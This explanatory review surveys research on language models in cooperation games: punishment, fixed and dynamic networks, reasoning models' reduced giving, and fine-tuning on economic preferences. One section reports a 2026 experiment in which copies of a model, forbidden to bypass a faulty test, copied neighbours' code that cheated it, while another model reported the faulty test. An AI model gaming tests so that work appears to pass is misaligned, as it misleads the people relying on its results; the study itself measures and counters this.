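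Models sometimes pay to enforce a norm. In *Outraged AI* (2025), GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models punished unfair splits of money more often than people did, and the cost of punishing deterred them less. But they were nearly as likely to punish a 16–14 split as a 20–10 one, whereas people punished more as the split became more unfair.

In a group game where players could pay to punish each other, the models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tended to punish the players who contributed most. Some did so in the first round, before anyone could have punished them, so those punishments weren't retaliation. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered the models'.

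A better test would have the same model judge donors and then act as one in the same game, with the same wording and payoffs. If it judges sternly and acts the same way, it should refuse to help Bob but help Ann, even though her last recorded move was a refusal. Jung and colleagues' experiment with strangers doesn't settle the matter because the prompt included a reputation score that already counted every refusal as bad, and a model could simply follow that score. The model would need to see what Ann did and to whom, and work out her reputation for itself.

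## Do models adapt to the network they are in?

The players described so far mostly faced one partner at a time or a series of strangers. In many real groups, people deal repeatedly with the same few neighbours, colleagues or suppliers, who each have their own contacts. Theorists represent such a group as a network with fixed links and compare it with a well-mixed population, whose members meet at random.

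A fixed network can protect cooperation because neighboring cooperators keep helping each other. People benefit from this under certain conditions. The first paper to test this directly on language models, from 2024, concluded that they don't and suggested building social norms into them.

### When a fixed network helps people cooperate

In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014) placed players on a ring and connected each one to the k nearest players, half on either side. In each round, a player could defect and give up nothing, or cooperate and give up 10 points per neighbour so that each neighbour gained 20, 40 or 60 points. Everyone then saw what their neighbours had done and earned.

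Players had to choose one action for all their neighbours. If your left neighbour defects and your right neighbour cooperates, you can't punish the first without hurting the second, so tit-for-tat isn't possible on the ring. The closest strategy is to cooperate when enough of your neighbours do.

In theory, cooperation should last on such a network when b/c is greater than k, where b is the benefit to each neighbour and c is the cost per neighbour. This rule comes from a model in which players copy successful neighbours rather than plan ahead. The rule is easiest to see when everyone has two neighbours, so that cooperating costs 20 points. Suppose a row of cooperators sits next to a row of defectors. The table gives each player's earnings at two levels of benefit (15 is my example, not from the experiment).

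| Player | Benefit of 60 (b/c = 6) | Benefit of 15 (b/c = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator inside the row | 100 | 10 |
| Cooperator at the edge | 40 | −5 |
| Defector at the edge | 60 | 15 |
| Defector inside the row | 0 | 0 |

Players at the edge can then copy whichever neighbour earned more. With a benefit of 60, the edge defector has a cooperating neighbour with 40 points and a defecting neighbour with 0, so it starts cooperating. The edge cooperator has a cooperating neighbour with 100 points and a defecting neighbour with 60, so it keeps cooperating, and cooperation spreads. With a benefit of 15, the edge defector keeps defecting because its cooperating neighbour has −5 points and its defecting neighbour has 0. The edge cooperator switches to defecting because its cooperating neighbour has 10 points and its defecting neighbour has 15. Both comparisons are tied at a benefit of 20, where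 b/c is 2, the number of neighbours each player has.

Above the threshold, a player earns back the points it spends on cooperating if even one neighbour cooperates. With six neighbours and a benefit of 20, which is below the threshold, a player spends 60 points to cooperate and needs three cooperating neighbours to break even.

As in the two-player game, defecting still earns more in any single round, on both sides of the threshold.

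Rand and colleagues first tested 109 students over 50 rounds on a ring, with two neighbours each and a benefit of 60. Cooperation stayed high when players kept their places and declined when the researchers reshuffled them every round. They then ran 15-round games with 1,163 people online, using every combination of two, four or six neighbours (k) and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 2, 4 or 6. In the second half of these games, cooperation held steady when b/c was greater than k and kept falling otherwise. Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 5.1% of the time when b/c was greater than k, compared with 14.1% when it wasn't.

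Many earlier experiments found that fixed networks didn't help people cooperate, and most used payoffs below the threshold. Two met the threshold and still found no stable cooperation. Rand and colleagues argue that design problems make both hard to interpret. One, by Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, ran only one session on each network.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the ring

*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) repeated these experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of people. It used groups of 8 and 25 players and ran each condition five times. (The payoff-scaling study described earlier was by a different Han.)

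The prompt closely followed the instructions the human players had received, but it began by telling the model to pretend to be a human in a laboratory. The experiment therefore measures how well the models imitate people, which may differ from how they would play without being told to pretend. The prompt also said that the game would last about 15 rounds, whereas the people in the 15-round games hadn't known the length.

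In the groups of eight, each player had two neighbours and b/c was 6, well above the threshold. Under these conditions, people cooperate more on a fixed ring than when their neighbours are reshuffled. GPT-3.5 didn't build lasting cooperation on the ring, and its cooperation rate rose and fell in a two-round cycle that people don't show. Unlike people, GPT-4 cooperated more when the researchers reshuffled the players than when it kept the same neighbours.

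In the groups of 25, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time, regardless of the number of neighbours or the benefit. GPT-4 cooperated often when it had two neighbours, especially when b/c was above the threshold, but much less as the number of neighbours grew.

Han and colleagues write in their abstract that language models "do not alter their cooperative behavior in response to network structures". That is a fair description of GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 did respond to the payoffs and the number of neighbours, although it didn't benefit from keeping the same neighbours. They report that GPT-4 tends to establish cooperation whenever the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) is at least the number of neighbours (k), which is almost the human rule (people need b/c to be strictly greater than k). Yet in the next paragraph they write that both models have minimal sensitivity to b/c and k.

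They also point out that defectors earned more than cooperators in every condition, whereas among people this advantage disappeared above the threshold. With GPT-4, the advantage may have persisted only because defectors were rare. A lone defector in a group of cooperators receives the full benefit from every neighbour and gives nothing, so it always earns more than they do.

In a separate test, a model started with four cooperating neighbours, and after five rounds the researchers replaced one, two or three of them with defectors. The results are averages over ten runs. This test comes closer to measuring reciprocity than the main experiment because the researchers controlled the neighbours' behaviour. GPT-4 defected more as the number of defectors rose, so it was cooperating conditionally. The paper is inconsistent about the other models. In the results section, Claude's cooperation also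 falls almost to zero with three defectors, but the discussion names only GPT-4 and Mixtral as models that adapted and describes the rest as playing at random.

Han and colleagues conclude that models lack the reciprocity norms that people use, and suggest "explicitly coding social norms, such as network reciprocity". They didn't test this remedy, and it isn't obvious what it would involve. Theorists use "network reciprocity" to mean the advantage that cooperators gain from being clustered together. This effect arises in a population without anyone having to follow it as a rule. In the model behind the threshold, players only copy successful neighbours.

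### Matching the group but not its members

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the people in Gracia-Lázaro's earlier experiment. It used the same two networks, a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each and an uneven network of 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours. A player earned 7 points from each neighbour when both cooperated, 10 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. The prompts called the moves "green" and "brown".

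The researchers first ran nine open models on the lattice. Cooperation varied widely between models, and the researchers chose a Llama 4 model for the remaining tests because it cooperated at the rate closest to people's. The table gives average cooperation rates for that model and for people.

| | People, fixed neighbours | People, reshuffled | Llama 4, fixed neighbours | Llama 4, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
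| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.2% | 29.1% | 23.8% |
| Uneven network | 40.5% | 32.2% | 31.4% | 36.1% |

Llama 4 also reproduced the human pattern over time, in which cooperation fell early and then held steady. This match is less impressive because the researchers had picked Llama 4 as the best of nine models on one of these networks.

The table also shows that fixed neighbours had no consistent effect on Llama 4's cooperation. It cooperated about 5 points more with fixed neighbours on the lattice and about 5 points less on the uneven network. People cooperated about 8 points more with fixed neighbours on both networks.

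Individual players matched less well. On the lattice, some people cooperated far more often than others, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. The copies of Llama 4 varied much less, with a standard deviation of 7, as expected given that they all had the same instructions. On the uneven network the spreads were almost equal, at 16 and 15 points, perhaps because the players there had different numbers of neighbours.

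The bigger problem is how the players responded to their neighbours. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues calculated how likely a player was to cooperate, given how many of its neighbours had just cooperated and whether it had just cooperated or defected itself. On the fixed lattice, Llama 4's rates differed from the human rates by an average of 39 percentage points after it had cooperated and 22 after it had defected. After defecting, Llama 4 also became *less* likely to cooperate as more of its neighbours cooperated, which is the reverse of reciprocity. The payoffs shown in the prompt might explain this, because a defector surrounded by cooperators has just received a high payoff, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

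The researchers then replaced a fifth of the players with ones that chose at random, as some people may have done in the original experiment. The group's response to neighbours became more like that of people, but a large gap remained. A group can therefore have a realistic cooperation rate even if its members don't reciprocate as people do.

### When players can single out a neighbour

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) used a game with the usual payoffs but let players choose a separate move for each neighbour, so they could reward one and punish another. The players were fifty copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, each with one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types, such as "Commander" or "Mediator". The table shows the share of links on which both players cooperated, over 20 rounds.

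| Network | Both cooperated | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Regular (four neighbours each) | 47.8% | 0.09 |
| Small-world, few links moved | 45.6% | 0.34 |
| Small-world, many links moved | 36.7% | 0.14 |
| Scale-free (a few players have many links) | 42.0% | 0.26 |

A small-world network is a regular network with some links moved to random places, which creates shortcuts. Qiu argues that these shortcuts let defectors break into clusters of cooperators, while the regular network's tight clustering protects cooperators. But the paper's own measurements contradict this explanation. Clustering, or how often two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other, was lowest in the regular network (last column).

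The regular network came first in two repeats with other random starting points, so the order may be real. However, its rate varied from 48% to 65% between these runs, more than the largest difference between networks in any one of them.

Two further tests suggest that the model wasn't reciprocating much. In two-player games, removing the record of earlier rounds left cooperation at 49%, even though a player can't return good or bad treatment it has no record of. The assigned personality mattered far more. Types labelled "Feeling" cooperated 76% of the time, compared with 22% for types labelled "Thinking".

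In the network games, the prompt included a short summary of how many neighbours had cooperated in the last round. When Qiu removed this summary, mutual cooperation fell to between 23% and 25% on all four networks, and the differences between the networks disappeared. The players still had their full history with each neighbour, so the network had apparently affected them through the summary.

The best-connected players had a large influence on cooperation. On the scale-free network, giving a sociable, cooperative personality to the 10% of players with the most links raised mutual cooperation from 44% to 68%, and giving them a commanding one lowered it to 28%. Part of this effect comes directly from these players' own choices, because they are at one end of many of the links being counted.

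Another way to single out a defector is to stop dealing with them. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) found that people who could often change their links tended to drop defectors and connect to cooperators, which kept cooperation high. Cooperation failed when people could change links only rarely.

Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, tried something similar with small open models. Eight players started with $1 each and played 16 rounds. Cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. After every round, players could keep or drop an existing link, or add a new one, knowing what the other player had just done. These are the cooperation rates when two copies of each of four models played together:

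| Model | Small-world (6.25 neighbours at the start) | Scale-free (3.5) | Random (2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 97% | 97% | 87% |
| Mistral | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 | 44% | 53% | 81% |
| Phi-3 | 28% | 31% | 37% |

Fardnia and colleagues credit the random network's structure with improving cooperation. But the three networks also started with very different average numbers of neighbours, as the column headings show, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of structure. The number of neighbours could easily matter, because a player who can't afford to cooperate has to defect. With six neighbours, cooperation costs 30 cents a round. If nobody cooperates in return, the player runs short of money after three rounds, whereas with two neighbours it could continue for ten.

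The study reports how many links players had over time, but not whether they dropped defectors more often than cooperators, which would show reciprocity. The prompt affected cooperation more than the network did. Players cooperated 65% of the time with neutral instructions, 89% when the prompt told them to maximise their own wealth and 93% when it told them to maximise society's. Overall cooperation rates on the three networks ranged only from 66% to 76%.

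### The network or its description?

A model gets all its information about the game from its prompt, so a change in the network can affect the model only by changing what its neighbours do or how the prompt describes the network.

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) separates the effect of a network from the effect of describing it to the players. Groups of four models exchanged messages before choosing whether to cooperate. In a ring, each player received messages from only two of the other three. When the researchers told players about this structure, the share of groups that cooperated fell almost to zero, although Llama players still cooperated 67% of the time and Qwen players 59%. Mixtral and DeepSeek players almost always defected. When the researchers used the same ring without telling the players, everyone cooperated. The drop must therefore have had something to do with the description,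 since the missing messages alone didn't reduce cooperation.

The same may be true outside social dilemmas. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), copies of gpt-oss-120b searched a map for high scores and could see their neighbours' results, but the network made no difference to their final scores. One sentence about where to start changed the group's earnings more than three times as much as the full range of network effects did.

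### Reciprocating or copying?

On Rand and colleagues' ring, a player who returns cooperation and a player who copies what most others do will often make the same move. Studies that show a model cooperating when its neighbours cooperate therefore can't distinguish reciprocity from copying. One way to distinguish them is to let the model watch players whose actions don't affect it, because if it still does what they do, it is copying.

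*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes close to such a test and uses a much newer model than the other network studies. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, most of them copies of gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that included a faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The rules forbade writing code to get round the test. Over five rounds, agents could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent in each network always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest.

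When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share that cheated was 12% after the same three rounds.

A neighbour's cheating neither helped nor harmed the agent that saw it, so the agent had nothing to reciprocate. Some of the copying may have happened because the neighbour's code showed the agent how to pass a test that it couldn't pass without cheating. In a simple choice between cooperating and defecting, an agent doesn't need a neighbour to show it how to defect. Still, the result shows that a frontier model can follow its neighbours for reasons unrelated to how they treat it.

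The tendency did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid ran the networks with only one model, but he tested others in small teams, where Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test.

The shape of the network had no clear effect. Cheating reached 34% of agents in randomly linked networks and 26% in clustered ones, but the experiment was too small to show whether this difference was real.

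Copying can also undermine cooperation directly. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B play a public goods game, in which players can contribute to a shared pot or keep their money. Everyone played with everyone else, and the researchers varied only who could see whose past moves. The group did best when nobody could see any individual's moves. Players tended to shift towards what they had seen others do, so free-riding spread. But reciprocity could produce the same decline, because a player who sees others contributing less may contribute less in return.

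With the number of viewing links fixed at 40, the group did worst in a "barbell", two tight communities joined by a narrow bridge. Ilami and Heydari describe this as the reverse of the human result, in which clusters protect cooperation. I don't think the two results are comparable. On a ring, neighboring cooperators receive each other's benefits, but in this game all ten players shared every contribution, so a cluster of cooperators gained nothing from watching one another.

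### Has anyone tested norm training on a network?

Han and colleagues suggested training models on social norms as a remedy in 2024, but no published experiment appears to have done this and then tested the model on a network. The closest work, such as *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), trains models in two-player games.

Success in those games may not carry over to the ring. A model trained on two-player games can learn to answer its partner's defection with its own, but it sees no examples of one neighbour defecting while three cooperate. If it retaliates against any defection, it also punishes the three cooperators, who may then retaliate against their own neighbours. If it waits until most of its neighbours defect, a lone defector can exploit it indefinitely.

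## Does training a model to reason make it reciprocate more or less?

Few developers train models on cooperative norms, but nearly all now train them to reason, mainly to improve their answers in mathematics, coding and similar subjects. Any change in how a model treats a partner is therefore a side effect. Two studies from 2025 found that reasoning models gave less and took more. This seems to conflict with Jung and colleagues' finding that the reasoning models they tested were better, on average, at distinguishing generous partners from extortionate ones.

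The two findings may concern different things. If reasoning training lowers only q, the chance that a model cooperates after its partner defects, it turns an unconditional giver into a conditional cooperator, who is harder to exploit. If it also lowers p, the chance that the model cooperates after its partner cooperates, it produces a defector. A single round can't show which has happened, because the partner hasn't yet made a move for the model to respond to.

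### Less giving in single rounds

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four models with reasoning counterparts from the same developers. They used three cooperation games, in which the model starts with 100 points:

- In the Dictator Game, it decides how many points to give away.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, it keeps its points or gives them all to its partner, who receives double.
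- In the public goods game, four players keep their points or contribute them. The contributions are doubled and shared equally, so a player who contributes 100 gets only 50 of it back.

Each model played each game 100 times. The prompt set no goal, and said that everything else, including any future interaction, was uncertain.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Share given (Dictator) | Cooperated (prisoner's dilemma) | Contributed (public goods) |
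|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Every cooperation rate fell, but by very different amounts. The Claude pair best isolates the effect of reasoning because it compares one model with extended thinking off and on. Its cooperation fell by only 4 and 6 points in the last two games. The OpenAI and Google pairs fell by 76 to 98 points, but the models within each pair may differ in more than reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so its rate there had little room to fall.

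Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason more. In the public goods game, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33% when it had to write 15 reasoning steps first. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond again cut contributions by 58%. These tests use the same model throughout, but the procedure may have pushed it towards selfishness. In one example, the last of five steps was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A request to reconsider can also imply that the first answer was wrong.

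The results for punishment are less consistent. In the game closest to retaliation, the model had given its partner 50 points and received nothing back, and could give up 6 points to take 30 away from the partner. All four reasoning models punished less often here than their non-reasoning counterparts. The rate fell from 13% to 4% for OpenAI's pair, from 100% to 74% for Google's and from 90% to 79% for DeepSeek's.

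When the victim was someone else, o1 punished 59% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-4o. But the DeepSeek and Claude reasoning models punished more than their non-reasoning counterparts. They also had higher minimum acceptable offers in the Ultimatum Game. DeepSeek-R1's minimum was 22 points out of 100, compared with 10 for V3.

GPT-4o nearly always gave, and nearly always punished on a stranger's behalf, but it retaliated only 13% of the time when it was the victim. Because GPT-4o showed little direct reciprocity to begin with, o1's lower cooperation rate mostly reflects less generosity.

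### Mixed groups

Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. They told the models after each round how many of the others had contributed, but not how many rounds there would be.

Groups of four GPT-4o players almost always contributed, while groups of four o1 players contributed only about 20% of the time. The GPT-4o groups reportedly earned 3,932 points and the o1 groups 740. These figures are consistent with a group's total gain over what it would have earned if nobody had contributed, which can be at most 4,000 points.

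In groups of two GPT-4o and two o1 players, GPT-4o's contribution rate started at 95% and o1's at 20%. GPT-4o's rate then fell and o1's rose until they nearly met, leaving the group's overall rate below 50%. The o1 players earned more than their GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 players earned less.

Both models moved towards what the others were doing, as conditional cooperators would, although players who copy the majority would do the same. If o1 was reciprocating, its low cooperation rate in the first round accounts for much of the later lack of cooperation, because four players who start by keeping their points have very little cooperation to return.

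### Free-riding with sanctions available

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave players a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each round, a player chose one of two groups, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot. The pot was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally within the group. Only one group allowed sanctions. Its members could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away.

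The design copies an experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues in which most of the human participants ended up in the group with sanctions. The human figure for joining that group covers only the final rounds, unlike the models' figure.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% | near 0% at the end | 1.66 |
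| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

All four ordinary models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. Their cooperation grew or stayed high over the 15 rounds, whereas o1-mini's collapsed. At low and medium effort, o3-mini contributed roughly 10 tokens whatever happened. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort swung between cooperating and defecting, but each was run only once, compared with five times for the others.

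The three o3-mini rows complicate the paper's title. They show the same model at increasing levels of reasoning effort. As effort rose, the model contributed more and used punishment more relative to reward. At high effort, players averaged 37 tokens a round. Their contributions would have given them about 47.5 each if nobody had punished, and they would have had 40 each if nobody had contributed or punished.

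High contributions aren't proof of reciprocity either. Llama 3.3 70B contributed more than people did, but it showed no reciprocity in Affonso's repeated games. It also relied almost entirely on rewards, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded.

Every player had to justify its decisions, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort these justifications by type. Players from the increasingly cooperative models appealed to the common good 63 percentage points more often than o1-mini players did, and mentioned influencing how the game developed, for example through sanctions, 38 points more often. The o1-mini players more often cited the Nash equilibrium (32 points), the advantages of free-riding (28) and a preference for simplicity (27). One o1-mini player explained that without sanctions, contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff".

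These differences describe free-riding better than they explain it, because a player that has already decided to keep its tokens will naturally give a selfish argument for doing so. The comparison is also between one model and four others, so it may reflect something particular to o1-mini.

### What a one-round calculation leaves out

Jung and colleagues published some of the reasoning that led Qwen3-8B to defect. In round 3 of one game, the model let x be the chance that its partner would cooperate. Cooperating would earn 3x on average, and defecting would earn 5x + (1 − x), or 4x + 1. Defecting earns more for any x, so Qwen defected.

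The arithmetic is correct, but it ignores the effect of Qwen's move on what its partner does next. Suppose that cooperating now raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by r, and that the next round takes place with probability w. For a player who plans to cooperate in that round, the extra cooperation is worth 3wr. Cooperating now is therefore worthwhile when

3wr ≥ x + 1

Against a tit-for-tat player who is about to cooperate, r and x are both 1, so the threshold for cooperating is w ≥ 2/3. In a single round w is 0, so a self-interested player who reasons correctly will always defect.

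This suggests a way to reconcile the studies. Reasoning may reduce unconditional giving, because giving doesn't benefit the model within a single round, but support conditional cooperation when the model also considers later rounds. Qwen's results fit this account well, since the one-sentence reminder about the whole game made it more selective. The rise in o1's contributions alongside GPT-4o is weaker evidence, since copying could explain it.

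Other results don't fit. Olmo, another of Jung and colleagues' reasoning models, barely distinguished between partners. A larger DeepSeek model, told to serve its long-run interest, correctly believed it was playing tit-for-tat but then reasoned its way out of that belief. Taking later rounds into account doesn't help a model that has misjudged r.

GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano are also hard to classify. Affonso lists them as non-thinking, but OpenAI released both as reasoning models. They almost never cooperated, even after their partner had. Looking ahead may have contributed to this, because Affonso's prompts gave the number of rounds. A player who expects defection in round 10, the last round, has no reason to cooperate in round 9, and so on back to the first round. That argument assumes that the partner reasons the same way, so a player who follows it against tit-for-tat loses points.

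### The same model with reasoning on and off

Most of these comparisons involve different models, so they can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Affonso tested two models with their thinking mode off and on, as well as DeepSeek-V3 and R1.

| Model | Cooperation rate | p | q | p − q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, off | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, on | 39.3% | 67.9% | 3.7% | 0.64 |
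| Gemini 2.5 Flash, off | 28.5% | 54.0% | 11.1% | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, on | 26.5% | 50.1% | 6.6% | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 31.0% | 54.8% | 8.8% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% | 0.28 |

Thinking made Claude and Gemini slightly less forgiving and barely changed their reciprocity. R1 cooperated more than V3 overall but was less reciprocal, because it forgave far more defections. This difference between R1 and V3 is the reverse of what the reconciliation predicts.

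Thinking "off" and "on" differ less than the labels suggest, because the models also wrote some visible reasoning with thinking off. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested models with no written reasoning at all, and reports that Llama 3.3 70B then cooperated in 100% of its prisoner's dilemma decisions, whether the prompt included none of the earlier play or a history length of 80. The model may have been cooperating unconditionally, but conditional cooperators that never met a defection would also have cooperated every time.

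*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash both with medium reasoning and with an instruction to answer without reasoning. The models played four repeated social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, each with a 0.8 probability of continuing after every round. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, Gemini averaged 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without. The scores depend partly on the other players, but they show no sign that reasoning before each move made Gemini a better or worse partner.

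However, switching reasoning off doesn't undo the training. A model that learned to calculate payoffs while being trained to reason at length might still act on that habit when it answers immediately.

### Models of 2026

The gap in single-round giving between models with and without reasoning has largely closed, because newer models without reasoning rarely give either. In the single-round games that Tewolde and colleagues ran, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, both versions of Gemini 3 Flash and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. It sometimes recognised that defecting was best but chose at random to "stay unpredictable", so not all of its cooperation was generosity.

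Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text written by reasoning models. If so, the two groups' training now overlaps. Their prompt also told models to maximise their own points, while Li and Shirado's did not, so part of the drop in giving may come from models following that instruction.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) found the same pattern in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Eight of nine models defected essentially every time, and GPT-4o was again the exception. But six of the eight always cooperated when the prompt described the other player as 100% similar to them. Their written reasoning increasingly included the argument that a similar player would make the same choice, so cooperating would lead to mutual cooperation, and it rarely mentioned the common good. This cooperation isn't reciprocity,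 but it shows that a model that calculates its own payoff can still cooperate in a single round.

The best recent evidence on conditional cooperation comes from *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 20-round games with three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) and three reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2). As in Jung and colleagues' tests, the partners were programs playing generous or extortionate strategies.

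The reasoning models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. The older models cooperated 74% of the time with generous partners. The paper reports 33.4% for extortionate partners, but this is probably a copying error, since the same number and margin of error appear for partners with a bad reputation. The study's other averages imply a figure between 20% and 27%. If that range is right, the reasoning models cooperated slightly more overall and were much more selective about whom they cooperated with.

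De Melo and colleagues also tried a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, often because they were matching a competitive partner. The reasoning models always cooperated. So they can identify when cooperating earns more, and their defections in other games don't come from a general bias toward defecting.

Both results fit the reconciliation, but they don't establish that reasoning caused the change. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the newer models also differ in size, training data and safety training. The newer models also had to explain every choice, which the older ones didn't have to do in the main runs. Even with reduced thinking, the newer models did better than the older ones in the harmony game, so the improvement probably comes partly from training, not just from longer deliberation.

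The three reasoning models behaved differently in the final round. With generous partners, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated with generous partners who had a good reputation, but not always with those who had a bad one. GPT-5.2's earlier cooperation therefore looks like an attempt to gain from later rounds, while Claude kept returning good treatment even when it had nothing more to gain.

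## Can a model be taught a cooperative norm from examples?

Supervised fine-tuning can directly target how a model treats its partners, which training a model to reason changes only as a side effect. A developer chooses a rule or a preference, works out the answers it implies in many situations, and trains the model on those answers. The training makes each word of the target answer more probable, given the prompt and the words before it. The model doesn't play the game during training, so unlike a model that learns from rewards, it gets no feedback on the payoffs of its moves.

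Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on two preferences from economics, neither of which is reciprocity. One agent was meant to care only about its own payoff. The other was meant to care about its payoff and also consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did. Both agents behaved differently from the original GPT-4o and from each other, but neither reliably followed its preference outside the training game.

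### GPT-4o before training

The researchers used three games, each played once with no history. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. In these versions of the Trust Game and the Ultimatum Game, each choice has two options, such as an equal or an unequal split. The researchers collected GPT-4o's choices for both roles 50 times for each of six sets of payoffs per game. The human figures come from 112 people in an experiment by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger.

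| Decision | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate first | 30% | 97% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after cooperation | 31% | 98% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate after defection | 6% | 2% |
| Trust Game: invest | 44% | 97% |
| Trust Game: return a share | 33% | 95% |
| Ultimatum Game: offer an equal split | 51% | 96% |
| Ultimatum Game: accept an unequal split | 91% | 92% |

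Lu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o cooperates too much and responds too little to incentives. People's willingness to be the first to cooperate ranged from 18% to 43% depending on the payoffs, while GPT-4o's stayed between 94% and 100%.

But GPT-4o didn't cooperate with everyone. The difference between the second player's two answers, p and q, was 0.96 for GPT-4o and 0.25 for people, so GPT-4o already reciprocated more strongly than people before any training.

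That result depended on the wording of the instructions, which the researchers had rewritten from the human version to better suit a model. With the original instructions, GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time after cooperation and 95% after defection, so its reciprocity was zero.

### Writing the two preferences as formulas

A strategy, x, consists of three numbers: the chance of cooperating as first player, then the chances of cooperating as second player after cooperation and after defection. The agent's beliefs about the other player, ŷ, are the same three numbers for that player. The self-interested agent chooses the x that maximises

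u(x, ŷ) = Σ η(x, ŷ, ζ) · π(ζ)

Here ζ is one way the game could go, such as the agent cooperating first and the other player defecting. The agent's payoff in that case is π(ζ), and η(x, ŷ, ζ) is the probability of that case if the agent plays x and the other player behaves as ŷ predicts. Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding up the results (Σ) gives the agent's expected payoff.

The moral agent maximises

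u(x, ŷ, κ) = (1 − κ) · Σ η(x, ŷ, ζ) · π(ζ) + κ · Σ η(x, x, ζ) · π(ζ)

The first sum is the same as before. In the second, x replaces ŷ, so it gives the agent's expected payoff if the other player used the agent's own strategy. This second sum has weight κ, which the researchers set to 0.5. Economists call this preference Kantian, after Immanuel Kant's principle that you should act only on rules you could want everyone to follow.

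For training, the researchers fixed the beliefs at 0.33, 0.28 and 0.11, close to how often people had cooperated in each position. One of their examples has the payoffs T = 90, R = 81, P = 38 and S = 34.

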